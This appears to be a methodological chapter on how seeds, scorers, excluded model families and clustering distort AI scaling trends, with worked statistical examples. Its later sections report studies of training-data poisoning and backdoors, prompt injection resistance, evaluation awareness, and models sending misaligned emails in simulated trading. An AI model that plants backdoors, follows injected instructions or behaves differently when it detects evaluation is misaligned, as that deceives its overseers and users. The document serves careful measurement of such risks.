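The random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data, may also affect whether a trend looks smooth or sudden. Researchers usually train one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, changing only the seed. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the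 most common result jumped from failure to success. Some seeds gave a smooth trend and others a sudden one, even with the same data, training settings and score.

Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 70% at the largest. An analyst with one run at each size has about a one in four chance of seeing two failures and then a success, which misleadingly looks like a threshold just below the largest size.

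The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the addition models on a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer. They also reset the last layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing group. This is good evidence that some jumps are real for an individual model, though it comes from toy models and partly reset ones, since training a large model 80 times would cost too much. The paper overstates Schaeffer's work by citing it for the claim that 8% of such BIG-Bench cases remain emergent. That figure is only the share that came from other metrics, and Schaeffer and his co-authors did not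 show that those cases remain emergent under a smoother score.

It is still unclear how far the choice of score explains sudden jumps in capability. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes the suddenness as contested. A jump in exact-match scores is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the models, but switching to a smoother score does not guarantee a predictable trend.

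The smoother score is not always the relevant one. If a cyberattack needs 20 correct steps, a model that gets 18 right may do no harm. An analyst can forecast the risk by fitting the success rate per step and converting it to a whole-task success rate, but the conversion requires an assumption about how errors cluster. Measuring whole-task success directly, as time-horizon studies do, avoids this assumption but needs many more tasks to detect rare successes.

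### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A trend can also change direction. In 2022, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest attracted 99 submissions, of which 11 won third prizes and none met the standard for a higher one. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a small mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models tended to keep the usual meaning.

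Entrants could develop their tasks on GPT-3, so they might have picked examples that exploited its quirks. To guard against this, the organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, and most of the winning trends held in most model series.

Even so, many of the trends did not continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, with performance falling and then rising as model size increased, and one improved steadily with size. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by a distractor, such as correcting the mistake in a sentence they should only repeat,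 while the largest can ignore it.

The trends also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added one solved example to each prompt, three of the four remaining inverse trends became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, performance on four tasks rose steadily with size, though on one of them this was because the smaller models had got worse. In these last runs, the researchers also changed the scoring, requiring the models to write out an answer that matched exactly, whereas earlier they had compared the probabilities of the listed options. The first version of the paper used modified prompts throughout, and later versions switched to the contest's own.

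A U-shape within one model family is fairly good evidence that size matters, because differences between developers cannot explain it. But PaLM had only four sizes, so each upturn depends on very few points. An upturn also does not mean that the models had solved the task, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on a task that tests whether models resist instructions hidden in their input, where performance first improved with scale and then got worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected this security problem to shrink.

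*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks that show another kind of inverse trend, in which models become less accurate as they reason for longer before answering.

### How often a trend is predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such cases are. They took published results from an earlier study, which had trained language models of various sizes and tested them on 46 tasks, and plotted performance on each task against loss. Performance improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to describe it well on only 18 tasks (39%). They classified the other 28 trends as inverse, noisy, sudden, absent or changing direction.

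They also found that small changes in setup could reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different text, an analyst has to measure their loss on the same text. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama appeared to do better at a given loss than models trained on another, called C4, when the analyst measured loss on C4. The C4 models appeared better when the analyst measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

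A second study also reported results for ten of the tasks, and three of them showed clearly different trends in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options and different prompts. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

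The 39% figure describes one set of models, so it is not a general rate. It also depends on how Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots, which they did by eye. The first version of their paper illustrated each category but gave no numerical cut-off. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson (2025) gave the same plots to OpenAI's o3 model and asked which trends were predictable, using three different prompts, one of them twice.

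| Category in the original paper | Plots | Strict prompt | Second prompt, first run | Second prompt, second run | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Noisy | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Changes direction | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sudden | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inverse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trend | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total called predictable** | **18 of 46** | **3** | **24** | **30** | **23** |

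Robertson concludes that the precise figure of 39% loses much of its meaning. The count of 3 is weak evidence for this, however. In that run, o3 rejected 17 of the 18 plots that the paper called predictable but accepted two that the paper called noisy, so it seems more likely to have misread the plots than to have applied a strict standard. The same prompt also gave 24 in one run and 30 in another, so part of the spread comes from o3 itself. The raters were all runs of a language model, so the test does not show how much people would disagree.

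The other three runs put the share between 50% and 65%, and none of the 13 plots that the paper called inverse or trendless passed in any run. The broader finding that irregular trends are common is therefore more robust than the exact percentage. In the published version, Lourie and colleagues define each category in words and add an R-squared for every fit. They defend the informal sorting by saying that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too. That is true, but a stated cut-off would at least let readers see how the count changes when the cut-off moves.

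The original sorting listed SIQA, a test of social reasoning, as noisy. According to the published version, the software used in the earlier study contained wrong answers for SIQA, and the analysis now leaves the task out, although the paper still gives the total as 46.

### Two scorers for the same safety test

Safety tests often involve free-form answers, so researchers must also choose how to judge them. In their study of 37 models, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 of them harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, in the original wording and in four other framings, such as a statement that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the response. They tested whether each framing changed how often each model complied, making 140 comparisons. Only one comparison was statistically significant when they scored the answers with a keyword rule, compared with 21 when a language model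 judged them.

On the original requests, the two scorers gave nearly the same average compliance, 17.9% by keywords and 18.0% by the judge. They differed on the framed requests. When the prompt described the situation as real, compliance fell to 12.2% by the judge but only to 17.3% by keywords. Comparing the averages on the original requests alone would have given no reason to prefer either scorer.

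The judge's result is more plausible because the judge can take account of meaning, but finding more effects does not make it right. The framing may also affect how a language model judges an answer. To settle this, researchers would need people to label a sample of answers under each framing.

The same problem can create a false trend with model size. Suppose that models of every size comply with 20% of harmful requests, but larger models refuse in more varied language. If a keyword rule misclassifies 5% of a small model's refusals as compliance and 25% of a large model's, measured compliance will be 24% for the small model and 40% for the large one. More test questions would only make this trend look more certain, so researchers need to check the scorer against human labels at several model sizes.

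## Dropping or keeping an anomalous model family

After scoring the models, the analyst has to decide which ones to include in the fit. Judging from the argument over Qwen, leaving out one family can turn a weak trend into a strong one. Real families differ in so many ways that it is hard to see how this happens, so it is easier to start with a small invented data set.

### Nine invented models

Suppose three families each have models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, so that x, the base-10 logarithm of size in billions of parameters, is 0, 1 or 2. All the scores here are made up.

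| Family (invented) | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A least-squares line through all nine points has a slope of 0.033 per tenfold increase in size and an R-squared of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.05 to 0.12, so the analyst cannot tell whether the score rises with size. Without family C, the slope is 0.10, the R-squared is 0.985 and the interval shrinks to 0.083 to 0.117. The predicted score for a model of 1,000 billion parameters is 0.27 with family C and 0.41 without it.

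Because every family has the same three sizes, the slope of 0.033 is the average of the three families' slopes (0.10, 0.10 and −0.10). No family follows it. The slope of 0.10 describes A and B very well, but a forecaster also needs to know how often a new family will behave like C, as one of the three families in this sample does. The narrow interval holds only if the next family resembles A and B, which the analyst assumed by dropping C.

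### Leverage and influence

Leverage measures how unusual a point's position on the horizontal axis is. For a straight line fitted to n points, the leverage of a point is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x. Here it is 0.11 for the middle-sized models and 0.28 for the smallest and largest. The scores do not enter the formula, so the models in C have the same leverage as those in A and B. Leverage identifies the models that could tilt the line, whether or not they do. In a risk trend the largest model often has the most, and there may be only one model of that size.

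Influence is how much the fit actually changes when the analyst removes a point. The usual measure is Cook's distance, which combines leverage with the residual e, the gap between a score and the line:

D = e² / (2s²) × h / (1 − h)²

Here s² is the variance of the residuals. The smallest and largest models in C have distances of 0.55 and 0.67, and no other model exceeds 0.22. One common rule of thumb flags points with a distance above 1, which would flag none of these models. Another flags points above 4/n, which is 0.44 here, so it would flag the smallest and largest models in C. Such rules are meant to find points worth checking, and a large distance is not evidence that a score is wrong.

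Suppose the analyst deletes those two models anyway. The slope becomes 0.10 and the R-squared 0.98, almost the same as after dropping all of C. The middle model of C remains and lies close to the new line. The analyst could truthfully report a fit to three families, although C's one remaining model is not enough to estimate a slope for that family. Deleting individual models can therefore hide a difference in trend between families that would be obvious in a plot with one line per family.

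Analysts can also calculate Cook's distance for a group of points. It is 1.73 for all of family C, compared with 0.44 for A and 0.46 for B. But removing either A or B would reduce the slope to zero, which is why some analysts refit the trend without each family in turn (leave-one-family-out). Which family looks anomalous also depends on the sample. If the sample had contained two families like C and one like A, an analyst would have been tempted to drop A.

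### Four reasons for leaving a family out

The clearest reason for dropping a model family is a measurement failure. The researcher may have run the family with the wrong chat template, or the answer key may have been wrong, as it was for the SIQA test of social reasoning. It is best to repeat the measurement and drop the family only if that is impossible. A researcher can usually establish such a failure from the raw outputs, without looking at the trend.

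An analyst may also drop a family because it lies outside the population the claim is about. If the claim is about chat-tuned models and C consists of base models, C should be excluded regardless of its scores. The paper must then state that restriction wherever it makes the claim, including in the abstract. This reason is easy to abuse, because an analyst can nearly always find a description that fits A and B but not C, and define the population that way afterwards.

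Suspected contamination is harder to judge. Leaked test questions would be a measurement failure, but, as the Qwen case showed, the analyst needs evidence that questions from that particular test leaked and an explanation of why the leak would bend the curve in the direction observed.

The remaining reason, that the family departs from the trend, doesn't justify dropping it, because the departure is evidence against a general trend. If analysts drop C for this reason, their claim that scores rise with size becomes circular, because they have kept only the families where scores rise with size.

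Few analysts would say they dropped a model family because it disagreed with the trend, and many would not recognise that as their motive. Readers therefore need ways to check an exclusion that do not rely on the analyst's stated reason. The most convincing evidence is a rule the analyst wrote down before seeing any scores, since the trend cannot have influenced it.

An exclusion rule written after the scores are known can still be sound if it does not depend on them. An analyst could apply "drop any family whose developer admits to training on this benchmark" without seeing the scores, but would need them to apply "drop any family with an odd pattern of scores". This matters because selecting models by their scores generally biases the slope, while selecting them by size does not if the curve has the right shape.

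The analyst should also apply the rule to every family, not only to the one that breaks the trend. A contamination check on all three families might disqualify A as well as C, leaving only the three models in B to fit the trend.

Finally, the analyst can report the fit with and without the anomalous family. One sentence is enough, such as "the slope is 0.033 with family C and 0.10 without it." This helps even when the exclusion fails every other test, because readers can then decide for themselves.

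### Filters in studies of training loss

Dropping data is common in scaling research, often for good reasons. Li and colleagues list several examples in their survey. Henighan and colleagues (2020) dropped their smallest models. Hilton and colleagues (2023) excluded early checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), as did Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) in the Chinchilla study. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) removed runs that performed badly because the model had too many parameters or had trained on the same data too many times. Ivgi and colleagues (2022) refitted their curve to random resamples of the data and removed outlying solutions.

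The case for these filters is that models with too few parameters or too little training data can skew the fit. A large model that has barely begun training has a high loss, which reflects its lack of training more than its size. Including it would mix the effects of model size and training progress in one curve.

Filters can still determine the result. Li and colleagues refitted three sets of training runs to predict the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, for which the usual rule of thumb is 20. For large compute budgets, the fit predicted a best ratio below 18 when they kept only runs with ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of 22 or more. Keeping only models of up to about 100 million parameters also changed the prediction substantially. They also tried leaving out the first 10%, 20% or 50% of checkpoints. Including checkpoints from the middle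 of training only sometimes made the fits more stable.

A rule that excludes early checkpoints does well on the tests above, because the analyst can set it in advance, apply it to every run and state it without mentioning the loss. Removing poor runs or individual outliers, such as the five points that a replication of Chinchilla dropped, needs more justification because the choice depends partly on the outcome. The checklist that Li and colleagues propose for scaling papers includes questions about whether all data points were used and whether any outliers were dropped.

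Analysts can justify filtering out early checkpoints because these are unfinished models that nobody intends to deploy. That reason does not apply to an anomalous model family, which consists of finished models that people use, so a forecast about AI models in general ought to cover them.

### Limiting outliers without deleting them

Analysts can also keep every point but reduce the effect of the outliers. Least squares squares each error, so one large error can outweigh many small ones. Huber loss squares an error r only up to a threshold δ, and beyond that the penalty grows in a straight line:

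L(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

With δ = 0.05, Huber loss penalizes an error of 0.20 seven times as heavily as an error of 0.05, whereas least squares penalizes it 16 times as heavily. This is useful when a few training runs have gone wrong for unrelated reasons and the analyst does not want to judge them one by one. Several papers in the survey use Huber loss, usually on the logarithm of the model's loss. When Li and colleagues compared it with squared and absolute error, the fits differed less than they did under many other analyst choices, though the recommended sizes still varied widely.

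In the invented data, Huber loss limits the influence of family C, but the analyst has to choose the threshold δ. The slope is 0.075 with δ = 0.05 and 0.05 with δ = 0.10. If δ is 0.14 or more, no error exceeds it and the slope is 0.033, the least-squares value. An analyst who picks δ after seeing the fit has much the same freedom as one who decides whether to drop C.

Huber loss also favors whichever trend most families share. Suppose a fourth family, D, scores 0.32, 0.22 and 0.12, so that scores rise in two families and fall in two. With δ = 0.05, every slope from −0.04 to 0.04 now fits equally well. Huber loss protects a fit against scattered errors when most points follow the same trend, but here they don't. It treats the deviations at the two ends of C as unrelated errors, even though C's three scores lie exactly on a straight line. If families may have different trends, it is better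 to estimate a slope for each.

### Gemma-2, a family that stayed in

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models are more vulnerable to data poisoning, the insertion of harmful examples into a model's training data. They fine-tuned (trained further) 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. One series, Google's Gemma-2, appeared to become less vulnerable with size, but they kept it in the main analysis.

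They used three data sets, which they call Harmful QA, Sentiment Steering and Code Backdoor. Each had 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were harmful. The outcome was the "learned overall score", the rise in a model's harmfulness score from before fine-tuning to after it. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 for Harmful QA and from −1 to 1 for the other two. They then fitted a regression of the form

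learned score = α_s + γ_p + β·log N

where N is the number of parameters, α_s is a separate intercept for each model series and γ_p is a separate adjustment for each poisoning rate. The intercepts are called fixed effects. If every Llama model is more vulnerable than every Qwen model, the intercepts absorb the difference, and β depends only on comparisons between sizes within a series. This removes much of the confounding between size and developer, though not differences in training between the small and large models of one series.

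The table gives β after each epoch, or pass through the training data, with the p-value in brackets.

| Data set | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

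All 15 coefficients are positive, and seven have p-values below 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in statistical software, the final Harmful QA coefficient means that a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.15 to the learned score.

When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the relation with size became significant for every data set at every epoch, except the first epoch of Code Backdoor, where it was marginal. Removing one of the eight model series raised the number of significant results from seven to 14 out of 15. They report this in one sentence without giving the new coefficients, so readers cannot see how much steeper the slopes became.

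Bowen and colleagues expected larger models to be more vulnerable, but the Gemma-2 series did not fit that pattern. Excluding it would have given them a nearly uniform result, and they had a reasonable argument for doing so, since they suggest that distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one) might explain the odd trend. Instead, they made the weaker result, which includes Gemma-2, their main one and reported the stronger one beside it. They explain that the stronger result would matter if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever made Gemma-2 different. The data on these 24 models cannot show whether that is the case, because it depends on future training methods.

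The abstract states that larger models are significantly more susceptible but omits Gemma-2 and the inconclusive Code Backdoor result, both of which the introduction covers. The p-values may be too small. The standard errors allow for related results within each model according to the text, but within each series according to the table's caption. If the caption is right, there are only eight independent groups, and the usual small-sample correction would raise the last Sentiment Steering p-value from 0.022 to about 0.06.

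### Correcting for having singled it out

Bowen and colleagues then asked whether the reversed trend in Gemma-2 was real. They had no prior hypothesis about which series would differ, and picked Gemma-2 because its slope was the lowest. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose all eight series had a true slope of 0.05 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05. The lowest estimate would average about −0.02, so one series would appear to have a reversed trend by chance alone.

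They corrected for this with a shrinkage estimator, which pulls each series' slope towards the average of all the series. In its simplest form the corrected slope is

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average slope), with w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

where σ is the true spread of slopes between series and SE is the standard error of the series' own estimate. To take invented numbers, suppose one series has an estimated slope of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.06, the average slope is 0.06 and σ is 0.08. Then w is 0.64 and the corrected slope is about −0.06. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves towards the average.

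After this correction, the reversal for Gemma-2 at the last epoch is well supported on Sentiment Steering, where the slope was −0.141 and the probability that the true slope was negative was over 99.9%. It is fairly well supported on Harmful QA (−0.063, 96%) and uncertain on Code Backdoor (−0.011, 64%).

They also used a hybrid estimator, which allows for the selection too but does not assume that the slopes come from a common distribution. They describe the two sets of results as largely in agreement, which is true of Sentiment Steering, where all five hybrid intervals lie below zero, but less true of Harmful QA. After the first epoch on Harmful QA, shrinkage gives a probability above 99.9% that the slope is negative, yet the hybrid interval runs from −0.067 to 0.060. At the last epoch both methods point to a negative slope, but the hybrid estimate of −0.122 is about twice as steep as the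 shrinkage estimate. The overconfident first-epoch probability may come from estimating standard errors with so few models in each series.

A negative slope could come from an unusually vulnerable small Gemma-2 model, so it does not establish that the large ones are unusually robust. Bowen and colleagues point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. That model is at the end of the size range, where a data point has the most leverage on the slope.

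### What later poisoning studies found about size

No later study has repeated the experiment on the same 24 models. The closest comparison is *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned 12 models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on data that was about 1% poisoned. It found no significant relation between model size and the attack's success rate (partial rank correlation of 0.05, p = 0.129), and concluded that the design of the poisoned data mattered far more.

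However, they grouped the models into three size classes and did not adjust for family. Both models in the largest class were from the Qwen-2 series. Their results for one task show a different pattern within families. Average success rose from 30.1% to 47.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen-2 models and from 33.7% to 46.5% between two Qwen-3 models, but fell slightly in Gemma-2, from 38.4% at 2 billion parameters to 35.8% at 9 billion. The fall in Gemma-2 is in the same direction as their overall result but is small enough to be noise. Fitting the eight models with a separate intercept for each series gives a rise of about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 36. This is compatible with both the trend that Bowen and colleagues found and no trend.

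Researchers who train their own models don't have to choose which model families to include, but they usually learn about only one training recipe. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three random seeds per setup. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed and 100 were not. The larger models had more training data, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Vulnerability therefore does not change with size if the analyst counts poisoned documents, but rises steeply if the analyst measures their share of the text.

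The scaling trend can also depend on the stage of training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that before instruction tuning, the effect of poisoning was roughly stable in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%, so the larger tuned models looked safer.

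*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured general damage instead of a planted behaviour. It fitted a power law relating the poisoned share of a model's training data to the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. Both the exponent and the constant increased with model size, but in a 774-million-parameter model both also drifted during training. An analyst who compares models at different stages of training could mistake that drift for an effect of size.

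A model can be an outlier in one study but not in another. Bowen and colleagues found the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 more vulnerable than other models of similar size, but it was unremarkable in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Its average success rate there was 38.4%, close to the 38.8% across all 12 models and below the 41.6% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. An analyst who dropped it from the first study as an anomaly would have had no reason to drop it from the second.

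## What a few models from fewer families can show

For a claim about AI models in general, the number of model families the analyst keeps usually matters more than the number of models, so the model count can be misleading as a sample size.

### Why models from one family are not independent

Data are clustered when observations fall into groups whose members share influences that the fitted line leaves out. If unusual training data lifts one model above the line, it will probably lift the rest of its family too. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines pseudoreplication as treating such observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In an example from *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020), a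 treatment is applied to pregnant rodents. The genuine replicates are the mothers, so ten pups from one litter count as one replicate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two of their 349 models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Other things being equal, the rate was 7.6 percentage points higher if the two models had the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher if they came from the same company. Most of the agreement remains without either link, so even separate families are not fully independent. However, models that make the same mistakes on individual questions do not necessarily deviate from a scaling trend in the same direction.

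Developer names are an imperfect guide to model families. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares model weights and finds that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports how often 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent misaligned emails in simulated trading. The standard deviation was 10.0 percentage points among models from the same developer, but only 2.2 points between the developers' averages. Independent models would have produced a larger spread between averages, so these data show no clustering by developer. However, the groups include several generations of models, and three developers are too few to rule out clustering.

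The cost of clustering depends on the correlation ρ between members of a group. If every family has M models, the variance of an average score is larger than it would be for independent models by a factor of

1 + (M − 1)ρ

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) calls this the Moulton factor and also gives it for regression slopes, where ρ measures whether errors push the slope in the same direction. With five families of three models and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2, so 15 models provide as much information as 7.5 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate that five models voting on each software package were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. That estimate is probably too low, because accurate models also agree when they are right.

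### Five intervals from nine models

In the invented data from the previous section, each family has three models. Scores rise by 0.10 per tenfold increase in model size in families A and B and fall by 0.10 in family C. The table gives five 95% intervals for the slope. Each is an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from the t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer independent pieces of information.

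| What the analyst does | Calculation | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all nine models as independent | 0.033 ± 2.36 × 0.036 | −0.05 to 0.12 | What is the slope if all models scatter independently around one line? |
| Drops family C | 0.10 ± 2.78 × 0.006 | 0.08 to 0.12 | What is the slope in families like A and B? |
| Gives each family its own intercept | 0.033 ± 2.57 × 0.042 | −0.08 to 0.14 | What is the slope if families differ in level but share one slope? |
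| Treats the three family slopes as the data | 0.033 ± 4.30 × 0.067 | −0.25 to 0.32 | What is the average slope across families in general? |
| Predicts the slope of one more family | 0.033 ± 4.30 × 0.133 | −0.54 to 0.61 | What will the next family do? |

The interval from −0.25 to 0.32 comes from treating the slopes 0.10, 0.10 and −0.10 as three observations. Their standard deviation is 0.115, and dividing by √3 gives the standard error of 0.067. This interval suits a claim about AI models in general, and it is more than three times as wide as the one for nine independent models. But it still assumes that families are random draws from a roughly normal population, which three slopes cannot confirm, and developers do not release models at random.

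Testing more sizes from the same families helps only up to a point. With G families, the variance of the average slope is

(τ² + σ²/S) / G

where τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes between families, σ is the scatter of models around their own family's line, and S is the sum of squared distances of the sizes from their average within a family. More sizes increase S but leave τ²/G unchanged. Here each family lies exactly on its own line, so a hundred more sizes of A, B and C would not narrow the interval at all. If new families kept the same average slope and the same spread, the analyst would need about 50 families before the interval excluded zero.

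### Intercepts, slopes and clustered errors

Analysts can write the possible differences between families into the regression:

score = β₀ + θ_i + (β₁ + b_i)·x + ε

Here x is the logarithm of model size, θ_i is how far family i is above or below the average, b_i is the difference between its slope and the average slope β₁, and ε is the scatter of individual models. Family fixed effects, which Bowen and colleagues used in their poisoning study, estimate each θ_i but set every b_i to zero. They make little difference for the nine invented models, because the families differ in slope but have almost equal averages (0.20, 0.22 and 0.20).

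A mixed model treats the θ_i as random draws from a population of families, and can include random slopes by treating the b_i the same way. Many researchers believe that random intercepts alone take care of pseudoreplication, but *Conclusions beyond support* shows that they give overconfident estimates when individuals respond differently to the variable of interest. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler found that the choice of model mattered little unless the effect differed between groups. They suggest starting with random intercepts and testing for random slopes. With three families and noisy scores, such a test would miss most differences in slope, so finding no evidence for random slopes is only weak evidence that the slopes are the same.

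Clustered standard errors leave the fitted line alone and change only its margin of error. The formula adds up each family's contributions to the error in the slope before squaring them, so errors that push the same way accumulate. It allows any pattern of dependence within a family but assumes independence between families. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the version that is typically most reliable amounts to refitting the line without each cluster in turn, which here means leave-one-family-out. For the nine models the refitted slopes are 0, 0 and 0.10, and the standard error is

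√(2/3 × (0.033² + 0.033² + 0.067²)) = 0.067

This equals the standard error from the three family slopes, because the families all have the same sizes.

The theory behind clustered standard errors assumes many clusters. With only three, the standard error is a rough estimate. An analyst who multiplied it by 1.96, the usual value for large samples, would get an interval from −0.10 to 0.16. Even if the family slopes were normally distributed around zero, an analyst using this method would find a trend in 19% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

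Resampling whole families has a similar weakness. For the nine models, it gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.10, because no resample can have a slope beyond that of the most extreme family. The problem shrinks as clusters are added. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, has 11 clusters, one for each task. For a difference of 64.8 percentage points between chat and a robot simulator, resampling gave an interval from 49.4 to 78.2, while a t-interval was a fifth wider, from 47.6 to 82.1.

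Another remedy, the wild cluster bootstrap, flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which had 22 clusters, it raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018 and did not change the conclusion. With three families as clusters, there are only eight sign patterns, and flipping all the signs gives a result as extreme as the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/8, or 0.25. The test can reach p < 0.05 only with six or more families.

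### When the largest models come from one developer

Suppose one developer's models with 1 and 10 billion parameters both score 0.15, and another developer's models with 100 and 1,000 billion parameters both score 0.25. Size makes no difference within either family, but a line through all four points rises by 0.04 per tenfold increase in size, with an R-squared of 0.80, and predicts 0.30 for a model ten times larger than any tested. Family fixed effects would correctly give a slope of zero, but only because each developer has models of two sizes. If the second developer had released only one model, that model would contribute nothing to the estimated slope.

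*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* has this problem at the top of its size range, where the only 70-billion-parameter model is from LLaMA-3.1 and the next largest is Gemma-3-27B. A higher score for the 70-billion model could come from its size or from Meta's training recipe. Fixed effects for family would give the most weight to the families that cover the widest range of sizes. For the ten non-Qwen models the paper names, the slope would depend mainly on Gemma-3, with 81% of the weight, followed by LLaMA-3.1 with 14%, Phi-3 with 5% and GPT-OSS with none.

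Release date can confound a trend in the same way. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that newer families reach a given benchmark score with less compute, but architectures and training data have both changed over time, so it is hard to tell from released models how much of the gain comes from each. They also note that pooling families makes the estimate more precise, but if the effect differs between families, the pooled figure may not describe any of them. Estimating each family's effect separately takes more models per family than most developers release.

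### How much picking the best layer adds

Each model's evaluation-awareness score comes from its best layer, which could also create a false trend because larger models tend to have more layers to choose from. The smallest Gemma-3 has 18 layers and LLaMA-3.1-70B has 80, so even if no layer contained any information, the larger model would have more chances of a high score.

The size of this effect follows from the noise in an AUROC. For a probe that only guesses, tested on n₁ prompts of one kind and n₂ of the other, the standard error is

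√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂))

With 200 of each, the standard error is √(401/480,000), or 0.029. If the layers are independent, the largest distance from 0.5 averages 2.1 standard errors over 18 layers and 2.7 over 80. The expected scores are then 0.061 and 0.077, a spurious rise of about 0.016. Real layers are not independent, because each builds on the output of the one before. That lowers both scores and could make the gap somewhat smaller or larger, but the gap should stay at about 0.02 or less.

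A rise from 0.061 to 0.077 between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters corresponds to a power-law exponent of 0.04, compared with 0.31 for the trend in Singh and Chaudhary's six models. Picking the best layer therefore cannot account for most of that trend.

The bias from picking the best layer matters more for weak scores. The best AUROC that Manek found for Gemma 2 27B was 0.586, which is three standard errors above chance. The best of 46 independent layers with no information would score that high about 7% of the time, so the result is less convincing than it would be for a single layer chosen in advance. Researchers can easily remove this bias by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and calculating the AUROC on the other half.

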